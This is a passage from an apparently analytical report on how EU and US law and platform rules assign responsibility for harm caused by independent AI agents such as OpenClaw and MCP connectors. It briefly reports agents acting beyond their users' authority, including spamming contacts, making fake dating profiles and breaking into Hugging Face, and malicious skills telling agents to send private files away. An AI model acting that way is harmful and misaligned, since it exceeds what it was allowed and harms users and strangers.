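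Users of Mia's free edition may also get fixes made for the paid one. She has to fix flaws in the paid edition, and if the code is nearly the same, copying a fix to the free edition takes little work. But the Act doesn't require her to copy it.

#### The firm that uses someone else's agent

A firm that builds a free AI agent into its product must check the agent before relying on it, but doesn't become responsible for the original project. Recital 34 suggests looking at the agent's history of security updates, searching public vulnerability databases and running extra tests, with riskier components checked more carefully. An agent that can run commands and read mail should get a thorough check.

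If the firm finds a flaw, it has to tell the maintainer, fix the flaw in its own product and, where applicable, share the fix. This could help small projects a lot, because the maintainer can receive a patch along with the report. The firm's customers also don't have to wait for a volunteer to fix the flaw.

A popular project might also receive the same report from 50 firms, each trying to meet its legal duty. The final guidance lets firms use established disclosure channels and doesn't prescribe a format for sharing fixes, according to the Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*. That should reduce paperwork, but someone will still have to sort through the duplicate reports.

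### Where OpenClaw's Foundation would fall

The OpenClaw Foundation looks like a steward under the Commission's tests. It pays engineers to maintain OpenClaw. Under Recital 19, software counts as intended for commercial use if manufacturers that integrate it also contribute regularly to its development or funding. Nvidia builds on OpenClaw and has supplied engineering time, so the project probably meets that test too.

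The sponsors' money doesn't make the project commercial, because the Act disregards how the development of free software was funded. The Foundation could even earn money from OpenClaw. In the March draft's example, a non-profit earns money from its free browser through deals with search engines, and the browser isn't on the market in the legal sense as long as all earnings after costs go to non-profit aims. The same would presumably be true of OpenClaw if the Foundation's statutes require this.

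Steinberger's role complicates this a little, because he still makes the main technical decisions. The Act would not have covered him when he released OpenClaw in 2025, since he was an individual with a free project. Creating the Foundation therefore probably gave the project some legal duties for the first time.

A steward's reporting duties depend on the help it gives. One that only handles branding and donations doesn't have to report anything. One that runs a project's servers must report severe incidents affecting them, and one that also provides engineers must report actively exploited flaws too. The Foundation employs engineers, so it would be in the group with the most duties.

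The date when the reporting rules start to apply to stewards is less clear. The rules, in Article 14, have applied since September 2026, but they cover stewards through Article 24, which seems to apply only from December 2027. The Foundation would still be wise to report any exploited flaw now. This would take little extra work because it already has a security policy and people who handle vulnerability reports.

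It is also unclear how much support an organisation must give a project to count as its steward. The Cybersecurity Coalition asked the Commission to exempt organisations that give only incidental help, but the final guidance does not exempt them. A company that lends an agent project one server may not know whether it needs a security policy for the agent.

### Is a text-only skill a product?

A skill written only in plain English is probably not software under the Act. The Act defines software as computer code, which the March draft says generally means machine code or instructions written in a programming language. The draft's wording doesn't support counting English as code, though one could argue that a language model interprets English much as other programs interpret code. A skill that includes a script does contain code and can be a product if its author sells it.

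Someone who sells a text-only skill for €10 therefore probably has no duties under the Act, even if the text contains instructions for an agent to send private files to an unsafe address. This is odd because VirusTotal found that most malicious skills in its collection contained no malicious code. Criminals would ignore the Act anyway, so the gap matters more for careless sellers. A company that includes the skill in an agent it sells should cover it in the risk assessment, because the skill becomes part of how that product works.

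Stores are mostly outside the Act as well. Under recital 20, hosting software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as making it available on the market. A store is a distributor only if it supplies the software commercially. ClawHub is open and run by OpenClaw's team, so it probably isn't a distributor.

### Is a hosted agent covered?

The Act covers software that people install, but generally not software they use only through a browser. If Mia runs her agent on her own server and charges €5 a month for access through a website, she is selling a service, and the Act would not apply to it, even though her server might store access tokens for thousands of mailboxes.

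Another EU cybersecurity law, Directive 2022/2555, covers cloud services, but according to recital 12 it applies to providers of at least medium size, so Mia's one-person business would be too small. EU data protection law would still apply to the mail she handles, so she would have some legal duty to protect it. But she wouldn't have to provide five years of security support or send the Act's 24-hour warning.

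This changes if users have to install an app that depends on Mia's server. The server then counts as part of the product, because the app can't do its job without it. The language model doesn't become part of her product if another company designed and runs it, but her risk assessment would still need to cover the model's weaknesses, such as prompt injection.

Mia's free, downloadable agent could also become commercial if it helps her sell the hosting. The March draft describes a free VPN app (a tool that routes internet traffic through another server) in which users can buy access to extra servers. Under the draft, the app counts as on the market because the developer sells the service through it. An "upgrade to hosting" button inside Mia's agent looks similar. A separate website that offers to host the agent looks more like optional paid help, though the draft has no example close enough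 to settle that case.

### Why the individual's free tool is outside

Twelve organisations warned in the Eclipse Foundation's open letter, *Open Source and the Cyber Resilience Act*, that the Commission's original proposal posed "an unnecessary economic and technological risk to the European Union." Open-source developers and foundations feared that legal liability and paperwork would discourage volunteers. Someone who publishes code for free has no income from it to pay for a risk assessment, and often doesn't know who uses it or for what. If the law made that person responsible for every use, the easiest response would be to stop publishing.

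The final Act largely accepts this argument. In recital 17, the EU's lawmakers also say that freely shared software contributes to research and innovation. The duties fall on those who make money from the software, who can include the cost of security in their prices. This seems fair. It is also practical, because a regulator could hardly inspect tens of thousands of hobby projects.

Placing the duty on sellers works best for components. When a hobbyist's code library ends up in a commercial product, the company selling that product has to check the library and fix its flaws. But people often install agents and connectors directly, without any company in between, and the Act then requires nobody to check the tool, however many credentials it holds.

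mcp-remote is a good example. Its main maintainer gave it away, so he would probably have had no duties under the Act when JFrog found a critical flaw in it. Cloudflare's documentation recommended the tool, but recommending a program isn't the same as building it into a product. Cloudflare would have had to check it only if it had shipped the code itself. The person who published postmark-mcp would probably have been outside the Act too, although other laws may apply to secretly copying people's mail.

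Individuals publish most connectors, so the share of tools outside the Act is probably large. That share is uncertain because some of these developers may sell a paid edition or work for a company.

If the EU extended the Act to any free tool that can read mail or run commands, many hobbyists would probably stop publishing or ignore the rules, as with the AI Act's high-risk duties. A much smaller duty, such as providing a security contact and safe defaults, would be easier to justify, but regulators would struggle to enforce it against volunteers around the world.

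Under recital 21 of the Act, the Commission can set up voluntary programmes in which someone checks an open-source project's security and attests to it. Users, companies or public bodies can pay for the check, so the developer doesn't have to. Minutes from a European Commission expert group describe these programmes as a priority, along with a proposed fund for maintaining open-source software in the EU's next long-term budget. The fund could pay for work that hobbyists can't afford, provided the money doesn't go only to famous projects.

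## Liability: the EU Product Liability Directive and American tort law

The Cyber Resilience Act is meant to prevent harm and mostly does not apply to hobbyists. Liability law determines who pays for harm after it happens, and can make developers more careful if they expect to pay. But in both Europe and the United States, people who use free agents will probably bear most of their own losses.

### Software as a product

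The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. A correction in May moved that date one day earlier. Lawyers disputed whether the previous directive, from 1985, covered software. The new one clearly does, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. It therefore covers the hosted version of Mia's mail agent, which the Cyber Resilience Act generally doesn't.

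Under the Directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. The Austrian developer Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, argues that this liability matters more to small software businesses than the AI Act does. That seems right for a mail agent, since the AI Act requires little of one.

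A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts have to consider its instructions, its foreseeable uses, the other products people will connect to it and any cybersecurity requirements. Several of the rules bear directly on agents:

- **Warnings don't make an unsafe product safe.** A company that sells an agent couldn't rely on a document like OpenClaw's trust model to excuse a defect.
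- **An attacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability.** If a thief exploits a flaw, the manufacturer still owes full compensation. A court can reduce the amount if the user negligently failed to install an available fix.
- **A missing security update can count as a defect** for as long as the manufacturer is able to supply updates.
- **Unpredictability is no excuse.** Under recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes.

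A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. This defence would rarely cover prompt injection, which is well known. It is less clear whether an agent that resists nearly all injections is as safe as the public can expect. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects the new rules' practical effect to become clear only with the first judgments.

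#### Which losses count

The Directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers the loss or corruption of private data, and damage to property unless the owner used it only for work. Only people, not companies, can claim. Januschewsky notes that the Directive removes the old €500 deduction for property damage, which makes small claims more worthwhile.

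The rule on data is stricter than the one on property. An owner can be compensated for damage to a laptop used for both work and private life, but not for the loss of a folder of photos used for both. Recital 22 explains this as a way to avoid too many lawsuits. The owner also has no financial loss to claim if they can restore the data from a backup at no cost.

A data leak is not a loss of data under the Directive, so the people whose mail postmark-mcp copied couldn't have claimed under it for the copying. Recital 24 also excludes purely financial losses, invasions of privacy and discrimination, unless they result from damage that the Directive covers. Most of the harm in the Cline, Moltbook and postmark-mcp incidents consisted of leaks or credential theft, so the Directive would have compensated few of the victims, even if every developer had been a commercial seller. Data protection law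 and national law may still give them a claim.

#### Help with proof

A user can rarely show what went wrong inside an agent. If the user's claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can require it in an understandable form. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the user suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctions in normal use.

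From December 2027, the second presumption will connect the Directive to the Cyber Resilience Act. If a seller ships an agent with unsafe defaults in breach of the Act, and an attacker uses them to wipe a customer's files, the customer won't have to prove separately that the agent was defective.

In very complex cases, a court may presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if the claimant shows that it is likely. Under recital 48, a claimant suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain how the system works. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

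### Which countries are ready

Each of the 27 member states has to pass its own law by 9 December. As of late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve other states had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany has since finished too. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria published a draft in October but had no bill before parliament on 4 December. At least four states have therefore finished, and probably more, because Slovakia and the Netherlands were close in the summer.

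The delays matter because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has turned it into national law. Courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, but an Austrian who loses data on 10 December may still have a weaker claim than a German with the same loss.

The old rules continue to apply to products on the market before 9 December, but updates will soon bring many agents under the new rules. If an update changes a product substantially, for example by adding a risky new function, recital 40 treats the result as a new product from the date of the update.

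### The exclusion for free software

The Directive does not apply to open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The tests are much like those in the Cyber Resilience Act, so Mia's paid edition is covered and her free one probably isn't.

The Directive usually does not cover non-profit organisations either. The OpenClaw Foundation may have some duties as a steward under the Cyber Resilience Act, but it is probably not liable under the Directive for damage that OpenClaw causes.

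Giving software away does not by itself rule out liability. Januschewsky thinks a free download on a company's own website counts as commercial, though he isn't certain. When Steinberger released OpenClaw as a hobby, its users had no seller to claim against, but a business that offers the same code to attract customers might well be liable.

#### The company that builds it in

When a company builds free software into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in that software. Under Recital 15, the original developer is not liable, because they never placed anything on the market. Suppose a company ships mcp-remote inside a paid assistant, and a hostile server uses a flaw in mcp-remote to delete a customer's files. The customer can claim against the company, but not against Glen Maddern, the developer who gave the code away.

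As under the Cyber Resilience Act, the burden falls on the company that earns money from the product. But if the customer installs mcp-remote separately, the company is liable only if it authorised or consented to the combination. Under recital 18, making a connection technically possible, or recommending certain brands, isn't consent. Cloudflare therefore probably wouldn't have become liable by recommending mcp-remote in its documentation.

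A person who changes the software substantially and then supplies it commercially counts as its manufacturer. Januschewsky applies this rule to people who rework a fork of an open-source project and sell it.

#### Small component makers

A developer who sells a component faces more liability than one who gives it away. Suppose Carl sells his calendar connector to a company that builds it into an office assistant. A defect in the connector deletes a customer's private files, and restoring them costs €3,000. The customer can claim the full amount from either the company or Carl. If the company pays, it could normally try to recover the money from Carl.

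If Carl's business is small, he and the company can agree in advance that the company won't seek to recover from him what it pays the customer. The customer can still sue Carl directly, but will probably sue the company instead because it is easier to find and more likely to have the money.

#### When a store is liable

A victim can sue an online platform only if the platform lets consumers make contracts with traders and presents the product in a way that makes an average consumer think the platform, or a trader under its control, supplies it. Even then, the platform can avoid liability by naming a responsible company in the EU within a month of the victim's request.

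ClawHub probably isn't liable, because it lists skills under their publishers' accounts and many of those publishers aren't traders. A store that sold skills under its own brand would more likely be liable. A skill that consists only of text may not be a product at all, because the directive's recital 13 excludes information from the definition. It also excludes "mere source code", which could cause disputes about tools that people download as code and run themselves.

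### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have made fault-based claims under national law easier by helping victims get evidence and by presuming, in some cases, that the defendant's fault caused the AI's output. It could have helped victims claim for some losses that the Product Liability Directive excludes, such as those caused by discrimination.

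*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament in October. Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, while the centre-right member Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. Kokalari's argument is weak on compensation, because the AI Act relies on regulators and fines and doesn't give victims a right to it. But a new law for AI companies might not cover hobbyists. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an interview with the Socialist member Brando Benifei, covers, among other topics, how to assign responsibility when several companies contribute to a system.

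### American tort law

The United States has no equivalent of the Directive. Compensation depends mainly on tort law, which covers harm outside contracts and differs from state to state.

The most general claim is negligence. The victim must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that the developer was less careful than a reasonable person would have been, and that this caused the loss. Shipping an agent with no login might be negligent if the developer knew that people would put it on the internet. Failing to prevent every prompt injection probably wouldn't be negligent, since nobody can yet prevent them all.

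Product liability can be stricter, but it usually applies only to those in the business of supplying products, which excludes most hobbyists. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two readers who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court treated the book's contents as ideas, not a product, but suggested that software might be different. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app. Judging by these two cases, an agent looks more like a product than a text-only skill does.

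#### The economic loss rule

Under the economic loss rule, people generally can't use negligence or product liability law to recover purely financial losses. They need an injury, property damage, or a contract that entitles them to the money. For example, California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses couldn't recover income lost because of a large gas leak, since the leak had not damaged their property.

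The economic loss rule, which generally bars tort claims for purely financial losses, prevents one mistake from leading to unlimited claims. It is a serious obstacle for users of agents, because an agent with access to a bank account can cost its user a lot of money without injuring anyone or damaging property. States have different exceptions, and courts disagree about whether lost data counts as damaged property.

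#### Whom an "as is" licence binds

Most open-source licences state that the software comes "as is", without warranty, and that its authors are not liable for damage. These terms can defeat many claims by a user who accepted them. A user who never saw the licence may have a better case, but a company that copies the code into its own product will find it hard to argue that it didn't know the terms. Courts in many states won't enforce such terms against claims of gross negligence or deliberate harm.

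If an agent damages the files or reputation of someone who never used the software, the licence can't bind that person because they never agreed to it.

A manufacturer covered by the EU Directive can't use a licence to limit its liability to an injured person. A hobbyist outside the Directive can still rely on the licence as far as national law allows. If Mia published nearly identical free and paid editions under the same "as is" terms, those terms would therefore protect her only for the free one.

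#### "The AI did it"

California's AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. Under this law, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused it autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

Liability under AB 316 isn't automatic, because a developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that someone else caused it or that the developer took reasonable care. But the law's wording covers hobbyists who write agents and people who run them, as well as large companies.

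At the federal level, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. This would settle the dispute over whether software counts as a product, at least for AI. The bill does not appear to have become law.

### Lawsuits so far

There appears to be no reported lawsuit against the developer of an independent agent tool, including OpenClaw. The known cases mostly concern large companies. A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in September after the company's own agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The suit relies partly on AB 316, and OpenAI calls it meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The day after the suit was filed, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability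 Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic considers liability for autonomous AI an open legal question.

Other suits test claims that could one day be brought against smaller developers. Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026) describes a design defect claim by a woman who says her ex-boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk her. She is suing over someone else's use of the product, as a stranger harmed by an agent would be. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes a suit over allegedly bad business and legal advice.

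Hobbyists' tools may cause harm even though there are no cases against their developers. Lawyers often work for a share of the compensation, so they have little to gain from suing a student who can't pay much.

### Three losses

Suppose Lena, who uses Mia's agent, has three separate misfortunes. For each, the table shows whom the victim would probably sue and who would probably end up paying.

| Loss | Place | Defendant | Claim | Main obstacle | Likely payer |
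|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted family photos | EU | Mia | Product liability for private data | The free edition is outside the Directive | Mia for the paid edition, Lena for the free one |
| Deleted family photos | US | Mia | Negligence or product liability | The licence, and the photos' low market value | Lena |
| Money sent with a stolen token | EU | Lena's bank | Refund of an unauthorised payment | The bank may say that Lena was grossly negligent | The bank or Lena |
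| Money sent with a stolen token | US | Lena's bank | Refund of an unauthorised transfer | The bank may say that Lena authorised access | The bank or Lena |
| Defamed stranger | EU | Lena | National defamation law | Finding out who ran the agent | Lena |
| Defamed stranger | US | Lena | Defamation | Proving that Lena was careless | Lena or her insurer |

#### The photos

Lena asks the agent to free up space on her laptop without touching her photos, but it deletes 12,000 of them, and she has no backup. If she bought the paid edition in Germany after 9 December, a court could treat the deletion as an obvious malfunction and presume a defect. If a recovery service charges €900, Mia would owe that amount.

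Lena's claim may be worth less if the photos can't be recovered, even though her loss is greater. She can claim for their sentimental value only if national law compensates that kind of loss. In the United States, courts usually look at market value, and family photos have almost none.

With the free edition, Lena would have to show under national law that Mia was careless. Lena's best argument would be that the tool had no approval step before mass deletions, especially if other users had already reported the problem.

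#### The money

A thief steals the token for Lena's agent and uses it to transfer €8,000 from her bank account. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the Directive excludes such losses, even when the agent is a commercial product. In the United States, the economic loss rule and the licence would probably defeat a claim against Mia. The thief is liable in both places but will be hard to find.

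Lena's best chance is therefore her bank. EU law generally requires banks to refund unauthorised payments unless the customer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. American federal law limits a consumer's loss to $50 if they report the theft of a card or login within two business days, but a customer who gave someone else access may have to bear the losses that person causes. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login will bear the resulting losses.

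Lena could reasonably argue that she gave access to the agent, not to the thief, but it is uncertain whether courts will accept this. If the thief took cryptocurrency from a wallet she controlled herself, she would have no bank to ask for a refund.

#### The stranger

Lena's agent writes an online review falsely accusing a builder named Omar of stealing from customers. Agents have already affected people who never chose to use one. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes an OpenClaw agent that sent unwanted messages to random contacts. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that another OpenClaw agent used a real person's photos for a fake dating profile.

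The Directive doesn't cover harm to Omar's reputation. If the accusation caused him a medically recognized illness, he might have a claim against a commercial manufacturer, but he would have to connect the illness to a defect. National defamation law is a more obvious basis for a claim.

In the United States, Omar would have to show at least negligence. If Lena lives in California, she can't defend herself by saying that the agent acted on its own. Omar would still have to show what she did wrong, such as letting the agent post without her approval. Mia is a less likely defendant because she neither wrote the review nor knew about it. American law generally protects the review site from liability for what its users post.

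Omar might not win even then. In May 2025 a Georgia court rejected radio host Mark Walters's defamation claim against OpenAI, partly because the journalist who received ChatGPT's false statement had not believed it. Omar would have a stronger case if a public review drove away customers.

### The judgment-proof problem

Victims who win a lawsuit recover little if the defendant can't pay. Economists call such a defendant judgment-proof. Suppose an attacker uses one flaw in a developer's tool to wipe thousands of computers, causing a $2 million loss. A developer with $20,000 can pay at most 1% of that, and the victims bear the rest.

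This also weakens the incentive to prevent the loss. Suppose a $2,000 security audit would lower the yearly chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%:

- For everyone together, the audit prevents an expected loss of 0.5% × $2,000,000 = $10,000 a year, so it is well worth the price.
- For the developer, it prevents an expected loss of 0.5% × $20,000 = $100 a year, so it is not.

A precaution is worthwhile for society if it costs less than the reduction in risk multiplied by the whole loss. A developer who thinks only about money will instead multiply the reduction in risk by their own savings, so raising the legal damages from $2 million to $20 million wouldn't change their calculation.

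The incentive may be even weaker in practice, because victims may not sue for a share of $20,000 and a developer can protect personal savings by setting up a company. But many developers care about their users and their reputation. Maddern fixed mcp-remote promptly, although he probably had little to fear from a court. Losing all of one's savings is also frightening, even if they cover only 1% of the damage.

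However, fear of liability may lead developers to stop publishing their tools rather than pay for an audit, a worry critics also had about the Cyber Resilience Act. Existing copies would keep working, but no one would fix them. Strict liability for hobbyists could reduce the supply of free tools without making the remaining ones much safer.

### Who else could pay

Insurance would give victims someone who can pay. An insurer could charge less to developers who use short-lived tokens or require approval for deletions. But if the yearly chance of a $2 million loss is 1%, the premium would have to be at least $20,000, which is all the developer has. If the chance is 0.01%, the premium would be $200 plus the insurer's costs. Insurers have little data for estimating that chance, and even $200 is a lot for someone who gives software away.

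Insurance makes more sense for sellers, who can include its cost in their price. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a December notice to German insurance brokers, warns that the new law can leave businesses with gaps in their cover. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their policies cover software, lost data and psychological injury. The European Commission must report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance.

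Users could bear more of the liability, especially for harm to strangers. They choose what an agent can access and whether it needs approval, so they can often prevent damage with little effort. But most can't assess a connector's code. If every mistake could cost them thousands of euros, cautious users would choose tools from large companies, even when a hobbyist's tool was just as safe.

Holding integrators liable, meaning the companies that build others' tools into their products, has fewer drawbacks. They can test the tool, pay for insurance and spread the cost over their customers. Some would avoid small projects or send maintainers long questionnaires, but others would contribute fixes, because replacing a useful component is expensive too. The Directive already takes this approach and American states could do the same, but it doesn't help people who install a free tool directly.

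Stores could pay for some of those cases. If ClawHub were liable for every malicious skill, it would probably either demand identity documents and fees or shut out unknown developers. A narrower rule would make a store liable only if it kept offering a skill after receiving credible evidence that the skill was malicious. The skill that JFrog reported on, which stayed on ClawHub until May, would be a good test case. The narrower rule would put little burden on honest hobbyists, but false reports could still lead a cautious store to remove their tools.

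For the remaining losses, EU countries may set up schemes to compensate victims when nobody is liable under the Directive or the liable party is insolvent. Under the Directive, these schemes should preferably not use public money. Companies that profit from agents could pay into one, which would protect users without charging volunteers. However, the Directive describes the schemes as compensation for people harmed by defective products, so it is unclear whether they could cover people harmed by free software outside its scope. A country could set up a separate fund for those people under its own law.

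## What model companies and account providers can block

Independent developers are rarely sued, but nearly all of them depend on companies that can block their agents without going to court. An agent needs a model and access to its user's accounts, and the companies that supply these can withhold them under their own terms. In 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all restricted other developers' agents in this way.

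### The end of "Clawdbot"

Steinberger gave up the name Clawdbot after an email from Anthropic (Business Today, *Why viral AI assistant Clawdbot was forced to become MoltBot*, 2026), but accounts differ on how hard the company pushed. Drew's *Why OpenClaw FKA Clawdbot Matters* refers to "legal threats". Steinberger said that Anthropic had been "really nice" and had sent an employee, not its lawyers (Briefly, *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic was 'really nice' in renaming email*). But he also said that he had no choice, and that even "Clawbot" wasn't allowed (Briefly, *Clawdbot creator says Anthropic 'forced' him to rename the viral AI agent*). Both of his statements can be true, since it is hard to refuse even a polite request from the company whose models most of your users rely on.

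Anthropic's request was reasonable, even though Steinberger had looked for a trademark and said he found none. "Clawd" sounds like Claude and was already the name of the mascot of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some users might have thought that Anthropic had made or checked a program that could run any command on their computers.

Changing the name did not make the program safer, and it briefly made things worse. While Steinberger was switching accounts, strangers took over the old names and used them to promote a cryptocurrency, so anyone still searching for Clawdbot could have found an impostor.

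### Claude subscriptions in other people's harnesses

Anthropic sells access to Claude by subscription and through an API. Subscribers pay a flat monthly price, starting at about $20, for use up to a limit. API customers pay by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Many OpenClaw users had connected the agent to a subscription, which was much cheaper for heavy use.

Anthropic's rules on this changed several times in 2026:

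| Date | What Anthropic did | Effect on OpenClaw users |
|---|---|---|
| February | Banned subscription logins in other tools in its documentation, then said nothing was changing | Confusion about what was allowed |
| 4 April | Stopped covering third-party harnesses under subscriptions, starting with OpenClaw | They had to pay for each use |
| Late April | Told OpenClaw's team that use through Claude's own command-line program was allowed again | They could use their subscriptions by that route |
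| Mid-May | Announced a separate monthly credit for outside tools | They expected a small allowance at API prices |
| 15 June | Paused the credit plan | Their subscriptions went on covering outside apps |
| 7 October | Added monthly API credits to its Max, Ultra and Team plans | Some got an extra allowance for use with an API key |

Engineer's Codex describes the February episode, and KOCPC quotes OpenClaw's documentation on the April reversal. The June and October changes appear on Anthropic's help page, *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan*.

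#### Security, cost or competition?

Anthropic gave cost as its reason. It told customers by email that outside tools put "an outsized strain on our systems", according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026). Subscriptions already had usage limits, but a flat price covers the cost of serving subscribers only if most of them stay well below those limits. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) notes that OpenClaw can run around the clock, including at night, when a person would stop typing.

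VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* also gives a technical reason. Most of the prompt that an agent sends at each step is the same as before. If the beginning hasn't changed, the model company can reuse its earlier work, which is called prompt caching. Anthropic designed its own tools to take advantage of this. Suppose an agent sends a 50,000-word prompt 100 times during one task. Without caching, the model has to process five million words. If reused text costs a tenth as much, the task costs about as much as processing 545,000 words, roughly one-ninth of the cost without caching.

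Security can't have been the main reason for the cut-off, because anyone could keep using OpenClaw with an API key, and the agent had the same access to files and mail either way. A narrower rule in Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* does protect users. It bars outside developers from collecting or storing people's Claude logins, so a break-in at one small developer shouldn't expose thousands of Claude accounts.

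The cut-off also helped Anthropic compete, because its own agents, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, kept the flat price while an independent rival lost it. Steinberger, by then at OpenAI, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers, according to The Next Web (2026). Cost was probably still the main motive, since Anthropic continued to sell OpenClaw users as much access as they would pay for. But Anthropic could have dealt with the strain just as well by charging for the computing each tool used, regardless of who made the tool.

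#### What users did

The Next Web reported that some users' costs could rise by up to 50 times. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* describes a smaller increase. Its analyst had a Claude Max subscription, which costs $100 or $200 a month, and estimated metered use at $25 to $50 a day. That comes to $750 to $1,500 a month, or about 4 to 15 times the subscription price, which the analyst found unacceptable.

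Anthropic offered a one-time credit and discounts to ease the change, according to InfoWorld's *Anthropic cuts OpenClaw access from Claude subscriptions, offers credits to ease transition* (2026). Users could also switch providers, because OpenClaw works with subscriptions from OpenAI and several Chinese companies. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) describes how OpenAI tried to win over heavy users in May. That competition may help explain why Anthropic paused its credit plan a month later.

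Anthropic's current guidance is confusing. Its help page says outside apps can draw on a subscription, but its legal page bars developers from routing requests through their users' subscription logins. Both statements may hold if an agent is allowed to start Anthropic's own program, in which the user has signed in, but not to handle the login itself. OpenClaw's documentation supports that method, but also describes another in which OpenClaw manages the subscription credentials. A hobbyist who copies the second method could lose access, since Anthropic reserves the right to enforce its rules without notice.

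### Google's suspensions

Google acted earlier and more harshly. In mid-February 2026, users who had connected OpenClaw to Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, lost access to Antigravity. Some were paying $250 a month. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that users received no warning and saw no obvious way to appeal.

Google said it cut off OpenClaw users because a large increase in "malicious usage" had slowed Antigravity for others, according to VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage, cutting off OpenClaw users*. "Malicious" was an odd word for paying customers, and Google acknowledged that some of them hadn't known about the rule.

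One suspended user posted Google's reply in the forum thread *Account Restricted Without WARNING*. Google had confirmed that the user tried OpenClaw "for testing purposes" and treated even that as a violation. The suspension also covered Gemini CLI (Google's command-line agent) and other services that used the same system. The reply didn't mention Gmail or the rest of the user's Google account.

Google later restored all the affected accounts automatically but kept the rule. In another thread, *Appeal for Account Suspension*, a user claimed never to have used OpenClaw and asked for a human review. Outsiders can't verify this, which is a good reason to have a proper appeals process.

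### Who may read Gmail

Google's rules for apps that read Gmail are more relevant to security. Google classes reading mail as a restricted permission. To offer such an app to the public, a developer must pass a review of the app's purpose, privacy policy and need for access. If the app can send mail data through the developer's servers, an outside assessor must also check its security every year. When Google announced this requirement in 2018, it expected an assessment to cost $15,000 to $75,000 or more. It has since introduced cheaper ones, but even a few hundred dollars a year is a lot for the developer of a free tool.

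An app that hasn't passed Google's review can have at most 100 users, and Google warns each of them that it hasn't verified the app. A personal-use exception covers apps used only by the developer or a few people the developer knows.

Suppose Mia, who gives away a mail agent, registers it with Google once for everybody. After 100 users she has to stop or go through the review. If she instead asks each user to register a private app, the process looks like this:

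1. The user opens Google's site for developers, creates a project and turns on access to Gmail for it.
2. The user gives the app a name. In Google's records, the user is now its developer.
3. Google issues an ID and a secret for the app, and the user copies them into Mia's agent.
4. The agent opens Google's sign-in page. Google warns that it hasn't verified the app, and the user clicks past the warning.
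5. Google issues an OAuth token to the agent on the user's computer, and the agent can now read the mailbox.

If 10,000 people do this, Google sees 10,000 apps with one user each. None comes near the cap, and each fits the exception for personal use. All 10,000 people run Mia's code, but nobody at Google has looked at it.

This isn't necessarily an abuse of the exception. The outside assessment is mainly meant to protect mail that passes through a developer's servers, and Mia never receives her users' mail. With private registration, there is also no central store of tokens to steal. But the agent may still send users' mail to a model company, and a bug in Mia's code could expose it.

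Private registration also makes it harder for Google to shut down a tool in an emergency. If Mia had registered one app for everybody and then turned malicious, as the developer of postmark-mcp did, Google could have disabled that app for all her users at once. With 10,000 private apps, Google would first have to work out that they all belonged to the same tool. People who register their own apps also learn to ignore a security warning.

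Gmail users with two-step verification can avoid registration by creating an app password, a long code that gives older mail programs access to the mailbox. An agent can use one too, but an app password is a worse choice because its access can't be limited to reading mail.

### WhatsApp

OpenClaw connects to WhatsApp unofficially. The user scans a code with their phone, as they would to use WhatsApp on a laptop, and the agent then appears as another of the user's devices. It can read the user's chats and send messages in their name. WhatsApp's terms forbid unauthorised automation, and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, can ban the phone number. A ban would affect the user, who might lose contact with family and friends, but not the developer. Giving the agent a separate number limits that risk.

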